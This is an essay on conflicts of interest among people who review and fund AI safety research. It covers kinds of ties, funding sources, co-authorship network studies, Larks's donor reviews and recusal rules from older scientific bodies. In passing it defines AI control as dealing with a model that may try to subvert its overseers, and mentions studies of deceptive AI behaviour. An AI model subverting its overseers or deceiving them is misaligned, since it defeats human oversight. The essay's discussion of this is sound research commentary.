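# Conflicts of interest among reviewers of AI safety research

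## Who judges AI safety research, and what ties them to it

AI safety research is technical work meant to prevent AI systems, especially more capable future ones, from causing large unintended harm. Some of it goes through academic conferences, but a great deal appears first, or only, as preprints, company reports and forum posts, partly because researchers find peer review too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complains in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Readers who want to know what the field has produced and how good it is therefore depend on a few people who read the work and write about it. Those people often belong to the field themselves. They may take money from the same donors as the researchers they assess, have worked with them, or be their friends.

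The most important write-ups here are state-of-the-field reviews, which periodically survey what AI safety researchers have produced. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* is a long list of research programmes with the main people, outputs, critics and funders of each. It is meant for new researchers working out their options, policy staff who need to know whom to ask, and donors who want to see what is already funded. Few of these readers could check the contents themselves, which is why they want a review.

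A reviewer can describe research, by reporting what work exists and what its authors claim for it, or grade it, by judging how good or promising it is. The 2024 list's compilers say they do not comment on quality, whereas the pseudonymous writer Larks compared AI safety organisations for people deciding where to donate.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is usually defined as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or action concerning a primary interest. The definition comes from medicine, where drug and device companies have long had financial relationships with the doctors and scientists who assess their products. The US Institute of Medicine adopted it in 2009, and the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* sets it out in full. For someone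 who reviews AI safety research, the primary interest is giving the reader an accurate account. Secondary interests include income, career and a friend's reputation. Most of these are legitimate and become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest.

Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it changes anyone's mind. It describes the reviewer's situation, and the Institute's committee distinguished it from an accusation of bias. Outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive. The committee also rejected the argument that professionals should be judged by their results and not their finances. Many people who rely on a professional judgement cannot assess it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. A new researcher who picks a topic based on a survey is in that position. If a secondary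 interest demonstrably distorts a judgement, the committee treats that as a different offence, such as misconduct.

The "appearance" of a conflict is harder to define, and usage differs. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, covers "actual or perceived" conflicts in its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*. The National Academies committee objected to this pairing because it implies that no real conflict exists until someone gives in to temptation, and because it lets uninformed suspicion count as a charge. The committee's usage is better for judging reviewers, because it counts reviewing a housemate's work as a conflict even if nobody notices, but doesn't count a critic's mere dislike of a reviewer.

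Reviewers' convictions are a separate problem. Many AI safety researchers believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and a reviewer who shares this belief may go easy on work that supports it. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that training, employment and a personal interest in a topic come with being a scientist and are not conflicts by themselves. That seems right as a definition, since otherwise every expert would have a conflict. But shared beliefs may still bias reviews, and averaging the scores will not remove an error that all the reviewers make.

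Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee asked how likely undue influence is, which depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. It also asked how serious the harm would be, which depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent holds the person to account. Discretion and accountability make a tie matter more for a grade than for a description.

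Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, show that describing research can leave little room for discretion. They gathered the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, found 80 that met their criteria, and sorted them by topic. Thirty-nine percent were about making better use of human feedback in training. One was about model organisms of misalignment (simple demonstrations of deceptive or otherwise worrying AI behaviour, built for study), and none were about controlling AI systems that their developers do not trust. They corrected a fault in their code that had excluded relevant papers from an earlier version, and anyone can use the dataset and code to check the count.

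Nobody can check a grade by recounting, because the grader picks the criteria and the weights, and the result may rest on a hunch about which research will matter in ten years. Descriptive reviews can still influence funding. Delaney and colleagues explicitly left open how promising each approach is, yet they concluded that three neglected ones might progress slowly without outside money, and a funder could act on that. A reviewer who wanted to help a friend's project could draw the categories so that the project fills a gap, without ever praising it.

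### The kinds of tie

A tie is any link between reviewer and reviewed. Open Philanthropy asks its grant investigators to declare several kinds: family, romantic partners, close friends, sources of financial support, prior employers, and professional mentors and mentees. This list is a fair guide to what people in the field consider relevant. In the same policy, Open Philanthropy acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants, and adds that such ties can provide useful information.

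Grants are the clearest case of a conflict of interest. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, ran an article criticizing the field's insularity, especially the influence of a few like-minded funders, including Coefficient Giving. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder, so the writer had a conflict of interest and published the criticism anyway. One article proves little about how grants usually affect reviewers, but it illustrates the difference between having a conflict of interest and being biased by it.

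A salary ties a reviewer to an organisation more closely than a grant does, because the reviewer's whole livelihood may depend on the organisation under review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international survey of the evidence on risks from advanced AI, acknowledges industry reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies build the systems whose risks the report assesses. The acknowledgements name only organisations, so they don't show who commented on which passage.

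People also carry ties from one job to the next. METR is a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, and according to Transformer, its founder and several of its researchers came from companies that make such models. It has also hired from Coefficient Giving and other funding and recruiting organisations linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that provides much of the field's money. A reviewer may feel loyal to a former employer or hold a grudge against it, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

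Co-authorship ties reviewers' reputations to their colleagues' work, so in judging that line of work they are partly judging their own. Fabien Roger wrote an influential 2024 paper on AI control (methods for getting useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers) with Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and Kshitij Sachan. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Roger among Anthropic's safety researchers and the other three among the main names in control. If any of the four reviewed control research, he would be judging his co-authors. Mentorship creates a similar tie, but between people of different seniority. The MATS programme pairs newcomers with established researchers, and applications have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, so the field is producing many such pairs.

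The best-documented case of ties through friendship and household dates from March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board. In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the funder disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder had consulted its technical advisers about the grant but did not specify which ones. OpenAI staff reviewed the text before publication. Hardly any other document in the field discloses so many ties, and the funder did so voluntarily.

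The same relationship later came to involve equity. Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic and is its president, and Karnofsky has stated that he is married to her and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Unlike a salary, equity rises and falls in value with the company, so a holder who judges that company's safety work stands to gain if the verdict reassures customers or regulators.

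Some reviewers also share a funder with the people they review. Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's 2025 survey, which names Coefficient Giving as a funder of work it covers, including research on making models forget dangerous knowledge. A harsh verdict would imply that the funder had wasted its money, so a reviewer who hopes for another grant may avoid criticizing a fellow grantee's work, even though praising it brings no direct gain.

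### Who pays for the field

How often a shared funder turns up depends on how many funders there are, and nobody publishes complete accounts of AI safety funding. The broadest attempt is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest. Its compilers describe many of their numbers as best guesses from public information and warn that some money appears twice, for example when one funder gives through another. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* is an outside tally for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants largely on the advice of expert panels. It assigns each of 89 recommended organisations to one or two causes, based on their websites. The only estimate of giving by AI company staff is in *Longview Philanthropy*, from the aggregator Longterm Wiki, and it deserves much less trust.

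| Source of money | Best available figure | Who gives it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $205m for work on advanced AI, from January 2024 to about the end of 2025 | Transformer | Unpublished grants could add an unknown amount |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to wealthy donors) | Over $60m in 2025; roughly $350m projected for 2026 | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | The projection doubles the rise of half a year |
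| Macroscopic Ventures | $100m planned for 2026 | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | A statement of intent in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34m in 2025, about 86% of it for AI | *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* | One person's sorting of grantees |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No separate amount | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* | Appears only as one funder among several |
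| AI companies | No total; over 500 full-time staff on the largest line of work | Arb Research | A loose estimate of people, with no budget |
| Governments | No total; British and Canadian institutes fund some programmes | Arb Research | Amounts missing |
| AI company staff | $27bn to $76bn expected in time from people at Anthropic | Longterm Wiki | A model's output, for all causes |

These figures do not add up to shares of a whole, so any percentage quoted for a single funder relies on a guess about the total. The largest gap in the data concerns the companies. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies, but Google DeepMind's published spending for 2024, £1.3 billion, covers all its activities and omits most of its computing costs. The headcounts are also unreliable. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated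 that more than 1,000 people worked on the methods companies use to adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. A year later, the estimate for much the same category was "more than 500", although the field surely did not lose half its workforce in what was then its biggest year of growth.

Among philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving's known grants averaged around $100 million a year, compared with some $29 million for AI from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Coefficient Giving's spending was probably rising too. Longterm Wiki records $63.6 million for 2024, though it labels this as money raised. If the figure is right, spending more than doubled in 2025. The true total could be higher still, since the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving across all causes at about $1 billion, and the unpublished AI portion is unknown.

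If Longview's figure holds up, the donors it advises could give more in 2026 than Coefficient Giving did in either of the two previous years. Both amounts would be much larger than the $20 million to $40 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans for 2026. The projection is based on a number on Longview's website that rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. A few very large gifts could account for that rise, and doubling it assumes that they will recur. More donors would make any two researchers less likely to share a funder, provided the new donors are independent of the existing ones.

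Money from company staff would not be independent in that sense. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which is mostly Anthropic stock. If even a small part of it reached AI safety non-profits, some reviewers of Anthropic's research would owe their grants to Anthropic's success. The pledges are still only promises, and the estimate depends on a February 2026 valuation of $380 billion.

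### What studies of the field's networks have found

The most detailed numbers on who works with whom come from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). Roytburg and Miller examined how far AI safety, which focuses on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, has separated from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as discrimination. They filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, first by keyword and then with a language model, and kept 6,442 on either subject. They classed each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in that author's papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

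Their main measure was homophily, the proportion of collaborations that stay inside one camp, which was 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. The overall figure is higher than either camp's because each collaboration between camps counts once in the total but also once against each camp. If *a* collaborations fall within safety, *b* within ethics and *c* across the two, the overall figure is (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*), while the figure for safety is *a* / (*a* + *c*). Random pairing between two groups of these sizes would give about 50 percent. The formula excludes authors with mixed output, who make up 51 percent of the network, so the overall figure probably describes only the more partisan half.

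Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, a real but moderate gap from the 21.5 percent that Roytburg and Miller would expect if the labels were random. They also stress that contact between the camps depends on a few brokers, though most of this concentration comes from the ordinary tendency of co-authorship networks to have hubs. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the camps, and the same authors still lay on 52.9 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

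The study shows that safety researchers mostly write with other safety researchers. It does not count how often any two of them have written together, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a reviewer from the field is to be judging a co-author's work. It also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much of the field's work appears. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a second study of the same divide, avoids some of these limits by collecting papers from a list of 35 labs and from individual authors, but a corpus built from known institutions will tend to miss people outside them.

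In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) conducted an ethnographic study of four parts of the field: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into a single community, in which recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other and moral conviction fuses with factual claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study for the field's heavy reliance on trust and reputation and its risk of intellectual monoculture. That paper proposes a code of conduct to address these problems, so its authors have some reason to emphasize them. An ethnography can show how a common bias might spread, but not whether the community's conclusions are wrong.

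To join the AI Alignment Forum, a venue for research discussion, a writer must win significant trust from existing members; working on alignment professionally is not enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than a stranger from the internet. Favouring familiar people is sensible when time is short, but it also makes the network harder for outsiders to enter.

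Safety researchers do criticize each other's work, sometimes sharply, and the critics have ties as well. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what a model computes) "misguided", and blames it on the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers associated with them. Arb Research lists him as an adviser to xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

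## The case for declaring ties and reviewing anyway

A reviewer with ties can declare them and review the work anyway. The argument for allowing this is that people with ties know things others don't, and that readers who know about a tie can take it into account.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that does mathematical research on AI safety. Larks attributes the grant largely to one reviewer being impressed by a single paper about assigning probabilities to unproved logical statements. Very few people could have judged that paper. Larks reviewed the field every year from 2016 to 2021, yet admitted to not really following the maths in another MIRI paper on the same problem. A rule that disqualified anyone who knew the authors might have left the funder without a competent reviewer.

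People acquire this kind of knowledge the same way they acquire ties, by working in an organisation, reading its drafts and talking to its staff. Larks thought that new organisations should get more of their money from people who know them closely, and that less expert donors should come in once there is a record to judge, as when a start-up goes public. On that view, reviewers with ties are most useful where there is the least published evidence. Readers can also check the least in those cases, so the usefulness of such a review depends heavily on whether they can allow for the reviewer's ties.

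Insiders barred from reviewing would still form opinions and pass them on. Several times, and only by chance, Larks heard respected people argue persuasively that work Larks had admired was very bad. Researchers mostly ignored weak work instead of criticising it in public, so someone outside the right social circles could waste a lot of time on it. If insiders publish reviews and declare their ties, outsiders can at least read opinions that insiders already share with each other.

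Larks's 2016 review shows how a reader can allow for a tie. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), had publicly explained why he was donating to MIRI. Larks reasoned that it would have been inappropriate for Cotton-Barratt to give to his own employer, so his choice was little evidence of whether MIRI deserved the money more than FHI did. It could still be some evidence for MIRI over a third organisation, though he had written little about the alternatives. Because Larks knew where Cotton-Barratt worked, he could tell which comparison to ignore without deciding whether Cotton-Barratt was biased.

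### Larks's reviews, 2016 to 2021

Larks set out to judge each organisation's output over the year and compare it with its budget, and likened the role to that of a securities analyst assessing possible investments. Some of this was arithmetic that anyone with the same figures could reproduce. To see how urgently an organisation needed money, Larks divided its cash and pledged funding by the next year's budget. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, had about $6.6 million at the end of 2021 and planned to spend $3.6 million in 2022, which gives 1.8 years.

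The rest was mostly judgement. Larks chose which papers to cover, said how good they were, and decided which organisation to credit when authors came from several. In 2016, for example, Larks gave FHI the credit for a researcher affiliated with both FHI and MIRI. A friendship could influence a choice like that, and readers couldn't tell from the text.

Unlike AI safety reviewers, securities analysts can be checked against later share prices and profits, so investors can see whether an analyst was consistently too kind to certain companies. Larks acknowledged that AI safety has no equivalent measure, because nobody can observe how much a paper reduces the risk. Readers therefore can't estimate a reviewer's bias from past results and have to rely more on what the reviewer discloses. If the reviewer is pseudonymous, readers can't easily look up the ties either.

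Larks's disclosures changed a good deal over the six years:

| Review | Work | Friendship | Money and household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Internship at MIRI; brief volunteering for Giving What We Can, a charity; a job application to FHI | Friends at "many" of the organisations | No statement |
| 2017 | The same | Friends at five named organisations, but not at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | No financial ties except as a donor; no romantic ties |
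| 2018 | The same | Friends at ten named organisations, and not really at eight others | The same |
| 2019 | Internship and volunteering only | No statement | Conflicts of an unstated kind with Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund; no other financial or romantic ties |
| 2020 | The same | No statement | Contract work by Larks's wife for Open Philanthropy; no other financial or romantic ties |
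| 2021 | None named | None named | A "large number" of conflicts that Larks could not disclose individually |

The 2017 and 2018 statements are the most useful, because they also list organisations where Larks had no friends. Larks told readers who worried about bias to give those organisations extra weight, but warned that having no friends there also meant knowing less about them directly. In 2017 Larks made significant donations to MIRI and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which worked on several kinds of catastrophe and had spent about $117,000 to MIRI's $1.9 million. An internship, several friendships and earlier donations could have biased Larks towards MIRI. Larks had no friends at GCRI, so a sceptical reader could accept that verdict more readily.

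A declared tie can also make a verdict more credible when the verdict goes against the tie. In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private by default. In 2019 Larks, who had donated to MIRI for many years, declined to donate again, citing its lack of disclosure and its already large budget. Readers who knew about the internship and the donations had good reason to take this seriously, since loyalty would have been a reason to keep donating.

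That same year Larks declined to evaluate Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund because of conflicts of interest with them. This recusal worked well alongside disclosure, since readers could see exactly which judgements were missing and look for them elsewhere.

### The 2021 statement

Larks had once sternly criticized other people's conflicts of interest. In the 2016 review, Larks called the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI "painful to read" and said that analysts should not normally share a house with their subjects or date their subjects' colleagues. A year later, Larks objected that MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had spent working time writing for a start-up he held a significant stake in.

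In 2021 Larks wrote that these very demanding standards had been easy to meet when there were few conflicts. Now there were many, and "another ethical constraint", which Larks did not specify, prevented Larks from disclosing them all individually. Readers should "assume I could be conflicted on any and all reviewed organisations." This was the least specific of Larks's warnings, but it was more prominent than the earlier disclosures, which had come at the end of the reviews. The 2021 review had a section on conflicts near the beginning, and Larks specifically told readers to read it.

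Larks then reviewed the organisations much as before. Before publication, representatives of 22 named organisations, up from six in 2016, received drafts of the sections about them, and Larks said there might have been others. This lets staff correct wrong budgets and point out missing papers, but it also lets them argue for a kinder verdict, and readers can't tell which happened. In a note on the 2018 review, Larks did record one change, the removal of language about the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative at that organisation's request, but didn't give the original wording.

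Larks also asked the organisations which other group they would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers and small projects, won easily. Larks pointed out that some of the organisations might have hoped for grants from that fund, but each could expect only a small share of any extra money the fund received, so most of the answers were probably honest. Larks added that the method could favour well-known and well-connected groups, and that organisations on friendlier terms with Larks were more likely to answer. This treatment of the organisations' self-interest is careful because it identifies the tie, estimates its size and considers which way it would push the answers, but readers had no such information about Larks's own conflicts.

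At the end Larks announced a donation to the same fund. As in earlier years, the passage was in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own conclusions before decoding it. Larks repeated there that, given the conflicts, nobody should treat the choice as a recommendation. But the reasons for it were hard to check. Larks wrote that the fund's public disclosure had been weak that year but that what it had shared privately was adequate. Readers could not see the private information, so they had to rely on Larks's summary, and they could not tell how far to trust that summary because they did not know whether Larks had a tie to the fund.

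Calling the choice a personal decision probably did not stop people from following it. Larks wrote the reviews for donors, who used them. One reader of the 2020 edition said it had moved them further towards giving to the Long-Term Future Fund, and another had used it to evaluate organisations quickly during a donation-matching campaign.

The 2021 review was the last in the series. Larks later explained that the work had become huge and "somewhat painful", and that it was never clear how many people it helped. The posts got plenty of upvotes, but so did others that had taken much less effort. Larks did not mention conflicts of interest as a reason. In reply, another forum user offered to consider paying for the past reviews and commissioning new ones for 2022 and 2023. Payment might have made the effort worthwhile, but it would also have given Larks a client with their own views about AI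 safety. Anyone who wants such reviews to continue must choose between paying reviewers, which creates this kind of tie, and relying on unpaid work, which few people will keep up for long.

### Why a blanket warning cannot rank the verdicts

A donor with a limited amount to give needs to know which organisation is better than which. Suppose a reviewer gives organisation *i* a score *s*ᵢ, made up of its real quality *q*ᵢ and a bias *b*ᵢ:

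*s*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ

The reader can guess at a reviewer's bias and subtract the guess from the score. If the reviewer has disclosed a tie to only one organisation, the reader will subtract more from that organisation's score, which may change its place in the ranking. But if the reviewer has said only that the bias might affect any organisation, the reader has no reason to guess differently for each, and subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking.

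Suppose a reviewer gives three organisations scores of 8, 7 and 6, and a tie can add up to two points. If the reviewer declares a tie to the first organisation only, its real score lies between 6 and 8, so it may not deserve its place above the second, but the second still clearly beats the third. If the reviewer instead gives a blanket warning that any of the scores may be inflated, the real scores lie between 6 and 8, 5 and 7, and 4 and 6, and the order of the second and third is in doubt too. A reader who takes this warning seriously will be less confident in every score but can't tell which one to revise, so their best guess is still the reviewer's original ranking.

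A blanket warning is more honest than silence, and it gives readers a reason to put less weight on this reviewer than on others, or to read the papers themselves. But Larks's intended readers had poor alternatives. Larks knew of nobody else making such comparisons in the early years, the later *Shallow Reviews* did not grade quality, and few donors could read the papers.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 page on its grant to OpenAI gave readers much more information, naming the housemates, couple and advisers involved. Readers could infer that all these ties favoured OpenAI and that they mattered most to judgements about the character and competence of its staff. But the page didn't connect the ties to particular parts of the decision, so readers couldn't tell whether the two advisers who worked at OpenAI had helped to assess the grant.

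People who disclose specific ties also expose themselves to attack. Larks could criticise Open Philanthropy for shared houses and office romances only because Open Philanthropy had admitted to them, while Larks's own 2021 statement gave critics no particular relationship to object to. If readers punish detailed disclosures but not vague ones, reviewers will learn to be vague. Readers who want to know about ties should count a detailed list in the reviewer's favour, even when the ties are uncomfortable.

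### A model disclosure

A useful disclosure would give the kind of tie, its size, its date, the likely direction of bias and the passages it affects. Here is one for an invented reviewer, Ines Calder, who has ranked five equally imaginary organisations:

| Tie | Size | Date | Likely direction | Passages affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee of Harrow Lab | Full-time salary, her only income at the time | 2021 to 2023; left on good terms | Favours Harrow | Harrow's entry and its place in the ranking |
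| Co-author at the Pell Institute | Two papers, one with Calder as lead author | 2024 and 2025 | Favours Pell and its methods | Pell's entry; the discussion of monitoring methods, which covers one of the papers |
| Grant from the Orrin Foundation, which also funds Harrow and Tarn Group | 60% of her current income | Since January 2026; renewal due in March 2027 | Favours Orrin's grantees and the topics it supports | The entries on Harrow and Tarn; the list of neglected topics |
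| Unsuccessful job application to Tarn | Reached the final interview | June 2025 | Probably against Tarn, though she may overcompensate | Tarn's entry |
| Tie to Wexcombe that she cannot describe | Less than 5% of her income | Current | Favours Wexcombe | Wexcombe's entry |
| No known tie to the Selby Centre | None | None | None | None |

Suppose Calder ranks Selby first, Harrow second, Pell third, Wexcombe fourth and Tarn last. Her ties give no reason to doubt Selby's position, since all the favourable ones are to its competitors. She has reasons to favour both Harrow and Pell, but the Orrin grant is current and much of her income depends on it, so a reader might want a second opinion before accepting that Harrow is better than Pell. Wexcombe came fourth despite a tie in its favour, so its low position is fairly credible. Her verdict on Tarn is the hardest to interpret, because the shared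 funder pushes it up, the failed application pushes it down, and nobody can tell the net effect. The sensible response is to ignore that verdict and find someone else's.

The size of a tie is the hardest thing to report. A reviewer can easily state a share of income, but friendship has no unit, and Larks's lists of friends did not distinguish close friends from acquaintances. Calder could say how often she sees someone, or whether she would expect an invitation to their wedding. These measures are crude, but readers would learn more from them than from the word "friend".

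The column for likely direction also needs some caution, because Calder is guessing about her own mind and has an interest in making the bias look small. She should give enough facts for readers to disagree with her. For example, a reader who has fallen out with a former employer might doubt that leaving on good terms settles the question of her bias.

It also helps to put each disclosure next to the passage it affects. Few people would read one of Larks's long reviews in full, and Larks advised readers to go directly to the organisations that interested them. In 2018, a reader who went straight to MIRI's entry would have missed the internship, which Larks disclosed only after the conclusions. One sentence at the start of the entry would have fixed this.

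This argument assumes that readers correct for a disclosed tie, rather than ignoring it or trusting the reviewer more for being candid. Experiments are needed to settle whether they do.

### What confidentiality and privacy leave out

Reviewers are not always free to disclose their ties. An employer may require confidentiality about a client, or a funder may not have announced a grant yet. A relationship involves another person, who may not want strangers to know about it. Open Philanthropy's OpenAI page made Daniela Amodei's engagement part of the public record of a grant, and a reviewer might reasonably refuse to publish such details about a partner or friend. A detailed work history with dates may also be enough to identify a pseudonymous reviewer.

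These are good reasons to withhold some facts, but rarely all of them. Larks wrote that the conflicts could not *all* be disclosed individually, which implies that some could have been. The blanket statement covered both kinds, so readers didn't learn about even the ties that Larks was free to name. A reviewer could name those ties, then mark the other affected organisations without saying why, as Calder did with Wexcombe. Even a bare mark restores the ability to rank, because it shows which verdicts need discounting. If the mark itself would reveal the secret, the reviewer can decline to grade that organisation and a few others, so that the omission doesn't point to any one of them.

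Someone else could also inspect the ties in confidence. When MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, Larks argued that donors should not fund people merely because they say they are doing good work, since they might have failed to produce anything or might be hiding something bad. Larks considered having major donors read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones. A reviewer with secret conflicts could similarly show the full list to someone readers trust, who could then state publicly which verdicts to disregard. That person would have to understand the ties well enough to judge their importance but not have the same ties, and in a small field such a person may be almost as hard to find as an independent reviewer.

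Even a complete list would cover only the reviewer's own ties. In 2018, 2020 and 2021 Larks thanked anonymous reviewers for their help, and readers couldn't tell whether they worked for the organisations under review. In the other three years Larks thanked the helpers by name. Other people can sometimes disclose missing ties. After the 2020 review appeared, a researcher commented that an Open Philanthropy grant had paid for work the review discussed, including the researcher's own salary. Such corrections depend on someone who knows about the tie reading the review and being willing to speak up, so they can't reveal ties that everyone involved wants to keep private.

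A list of ties also does not show what a reviewer has chosen not to say. Larks disapproved of the field's habit of staying silent about weak research but mostly followed it, partly out of a dislike of conflict, and told readers so. In 2017 Larks also declined to name papers that improved safety in a narrow sense while probably speeding up the development of unsafe AI. Readers of these reviews could learn which work Larks admired, but they could not safely infer whether Larks thought well or badly of a paper that went unmentioned.

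## The case for recusal and formal conflict rules

When a reviewer discloses a conflict of interest but stays on, they still write the verdict, and readers have to correct for any bias. Recusal keeps that reviewer out of the decision. Its supporters argue that people can't see their own bias. A reviewer who goes easy on a friend's paper usually believes the paper is good, so even a sincere assurance of fairness is worth very little. Under a recusal rule, reviewers instead report facts, such as who paid them and when.

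Recusal rules should be written before anyone needs them. By 2021 Larks's conflicts had multiplied, but Larks alone still decided whether to keep reviewing. Larks may have decided well, but anyone in that position stands to lose a year's work by stepping aside and will tend to find reasons not to. That temptation matters much less if someone else applies a rule written earlier. Recusal also no longer looks like an accusation, because everyone with the same tie is treated the same way.

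Conflict rules can also benefit the people under review. A lab that does excellent work gains little from the praise of a reviewer who lives with its chief scientist. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for the study panels of a worldwide network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict can undermine a report even when its panel is competent.

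### The parts of a rule

A conflict-of-interest rule has to specify which ties count, how far back they count, who decides, and what a person with such a tie may still do. Organizations in older fields have written rules that answer these questions in several ways. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes experts to judge whether substances and exposures cause cancer, and publishes the results as its Monographs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) surveys climate research for governments. Cochrane is a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence.

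Cochrane's *Conflict of Interest policy* (2020) limits only financial conflicts. A review's first and last authors, and at least two-thirds of the whole team, must be free of relevant ones. Authors must also declare relevant non-financial interests, but these don't count towards the limit. Even declaring friendships and family ties was contentious. When Cochrane (2019) consulted on the new policy, 60 percent of respondents wanted authors to declare relevant interests held by a partner or close relative, 33 percent did not, and some pointed out that such declarations would be hard to check.

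In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by science academies, reviewed how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) worked and recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy. According to an IPCC background paper, the Council suggested that the policy consider how far authors would be reviewing their own work or their employer's, and that it distinguish a conflict from a strong point of view. The first suggestion would greatly affect AI safety reviews, because active researchers write these reviews and often helped write the papers being reviewed.

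Cochrane (2023) counts interests held at any time from 36 months before authors submit a manuscript until its publication. Any cut-off is arbitrary. Ines Calder, the invented reviewer who used to work at Harrow Lab, left in 2023, so that tie would lapse during 2026 even if she still felt loyal to the lab. But a much longer window would catch most people who have worked in the field, because it is young and staff change jobs often.

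Someone then has to apply the rule. The IPCC adopted its policy in May 2011 and that November set up a committee to handle conflicts, with the thirteen elected members of its Executive Committee and two people with legal expertise. The version of the policy published by the IPCC (2024) covers senior leaders, the authors responsible for a report's content, the editors who oversee its review, and technical staff. Most committee members therefore judge other people's conflicts while holding posts the policy also covers. Cochrane has arbiters and a panel, and its policy provides for appeals and audits. A state-of-the-field review with three authors can't copy either structure, but it could ask one person outside the team to rule on its authors' ties before work begins.

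IARC has the most useful rule on what experts with a conflict of interest may still do. It calls them "invited specialists" and lets them take part in a limited role. In a list of participants for one meeting, IARC (2019) states that they may not chair the meeting or a subgroup, or draft text that describes or interprets cancer data. The ban sensibly covers description, since a writer can favour a study by choosing what to report about it. Similarly, an AI company's researcher could explain to a reviewer how an experiment worked, while someone else writes the entry about it.

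Cochrane limits how many members of a review team may have relevant financial ties, rather than which tasks they may do. A team of six may include two such authors, provided neither is first or last. The earlier policy required only a majority of the team to be free of conflicts, and Cochrane raised the required share for reviews registered after January 2020. The limit is easy to check from a list of authors, but it offers less protection when a team divides the work by topic, because a middle author with financial ties may be the only one who understands a given chapter.

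The IPCC and IARC also differ on whether to make disclosures public. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* is marked "confidential", whereas IARC prints significant conflicts next to participants' names and tells readers where to report any that are missing. Confidential forms suit facts that involve other people, and would have let Larks report ties that Larks could not publish. But the public then has to trust whoever reads the forms, and a colleague who knows about an undeclared tie can't tell that it was left out.

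### The rules of the AI bodies

The two international surveys of AI research have published much less about how they handle conflicts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contributors with their affiliations, and a separate document sets out its procedures. According to the UK government page that introduces this document, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the procedures are meant to ensure openness, transparency, a range of expertise and evidence-based evaluation. The page explains how to record disagreement among experts but doesn't mention declarations of interest or recusal.

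An affiliation discloses little about a contributor's funding. Readers can see that one contributor works at Apollo Research, but not who funds Apollo. Another contributor is listed only as "Independent" and could be living on savings or on a grant from a foundation that also pays half the researchers in the report. Readers can't identify a shared philanthropic funder from the list, so they can't allow for that funder's possible influence.

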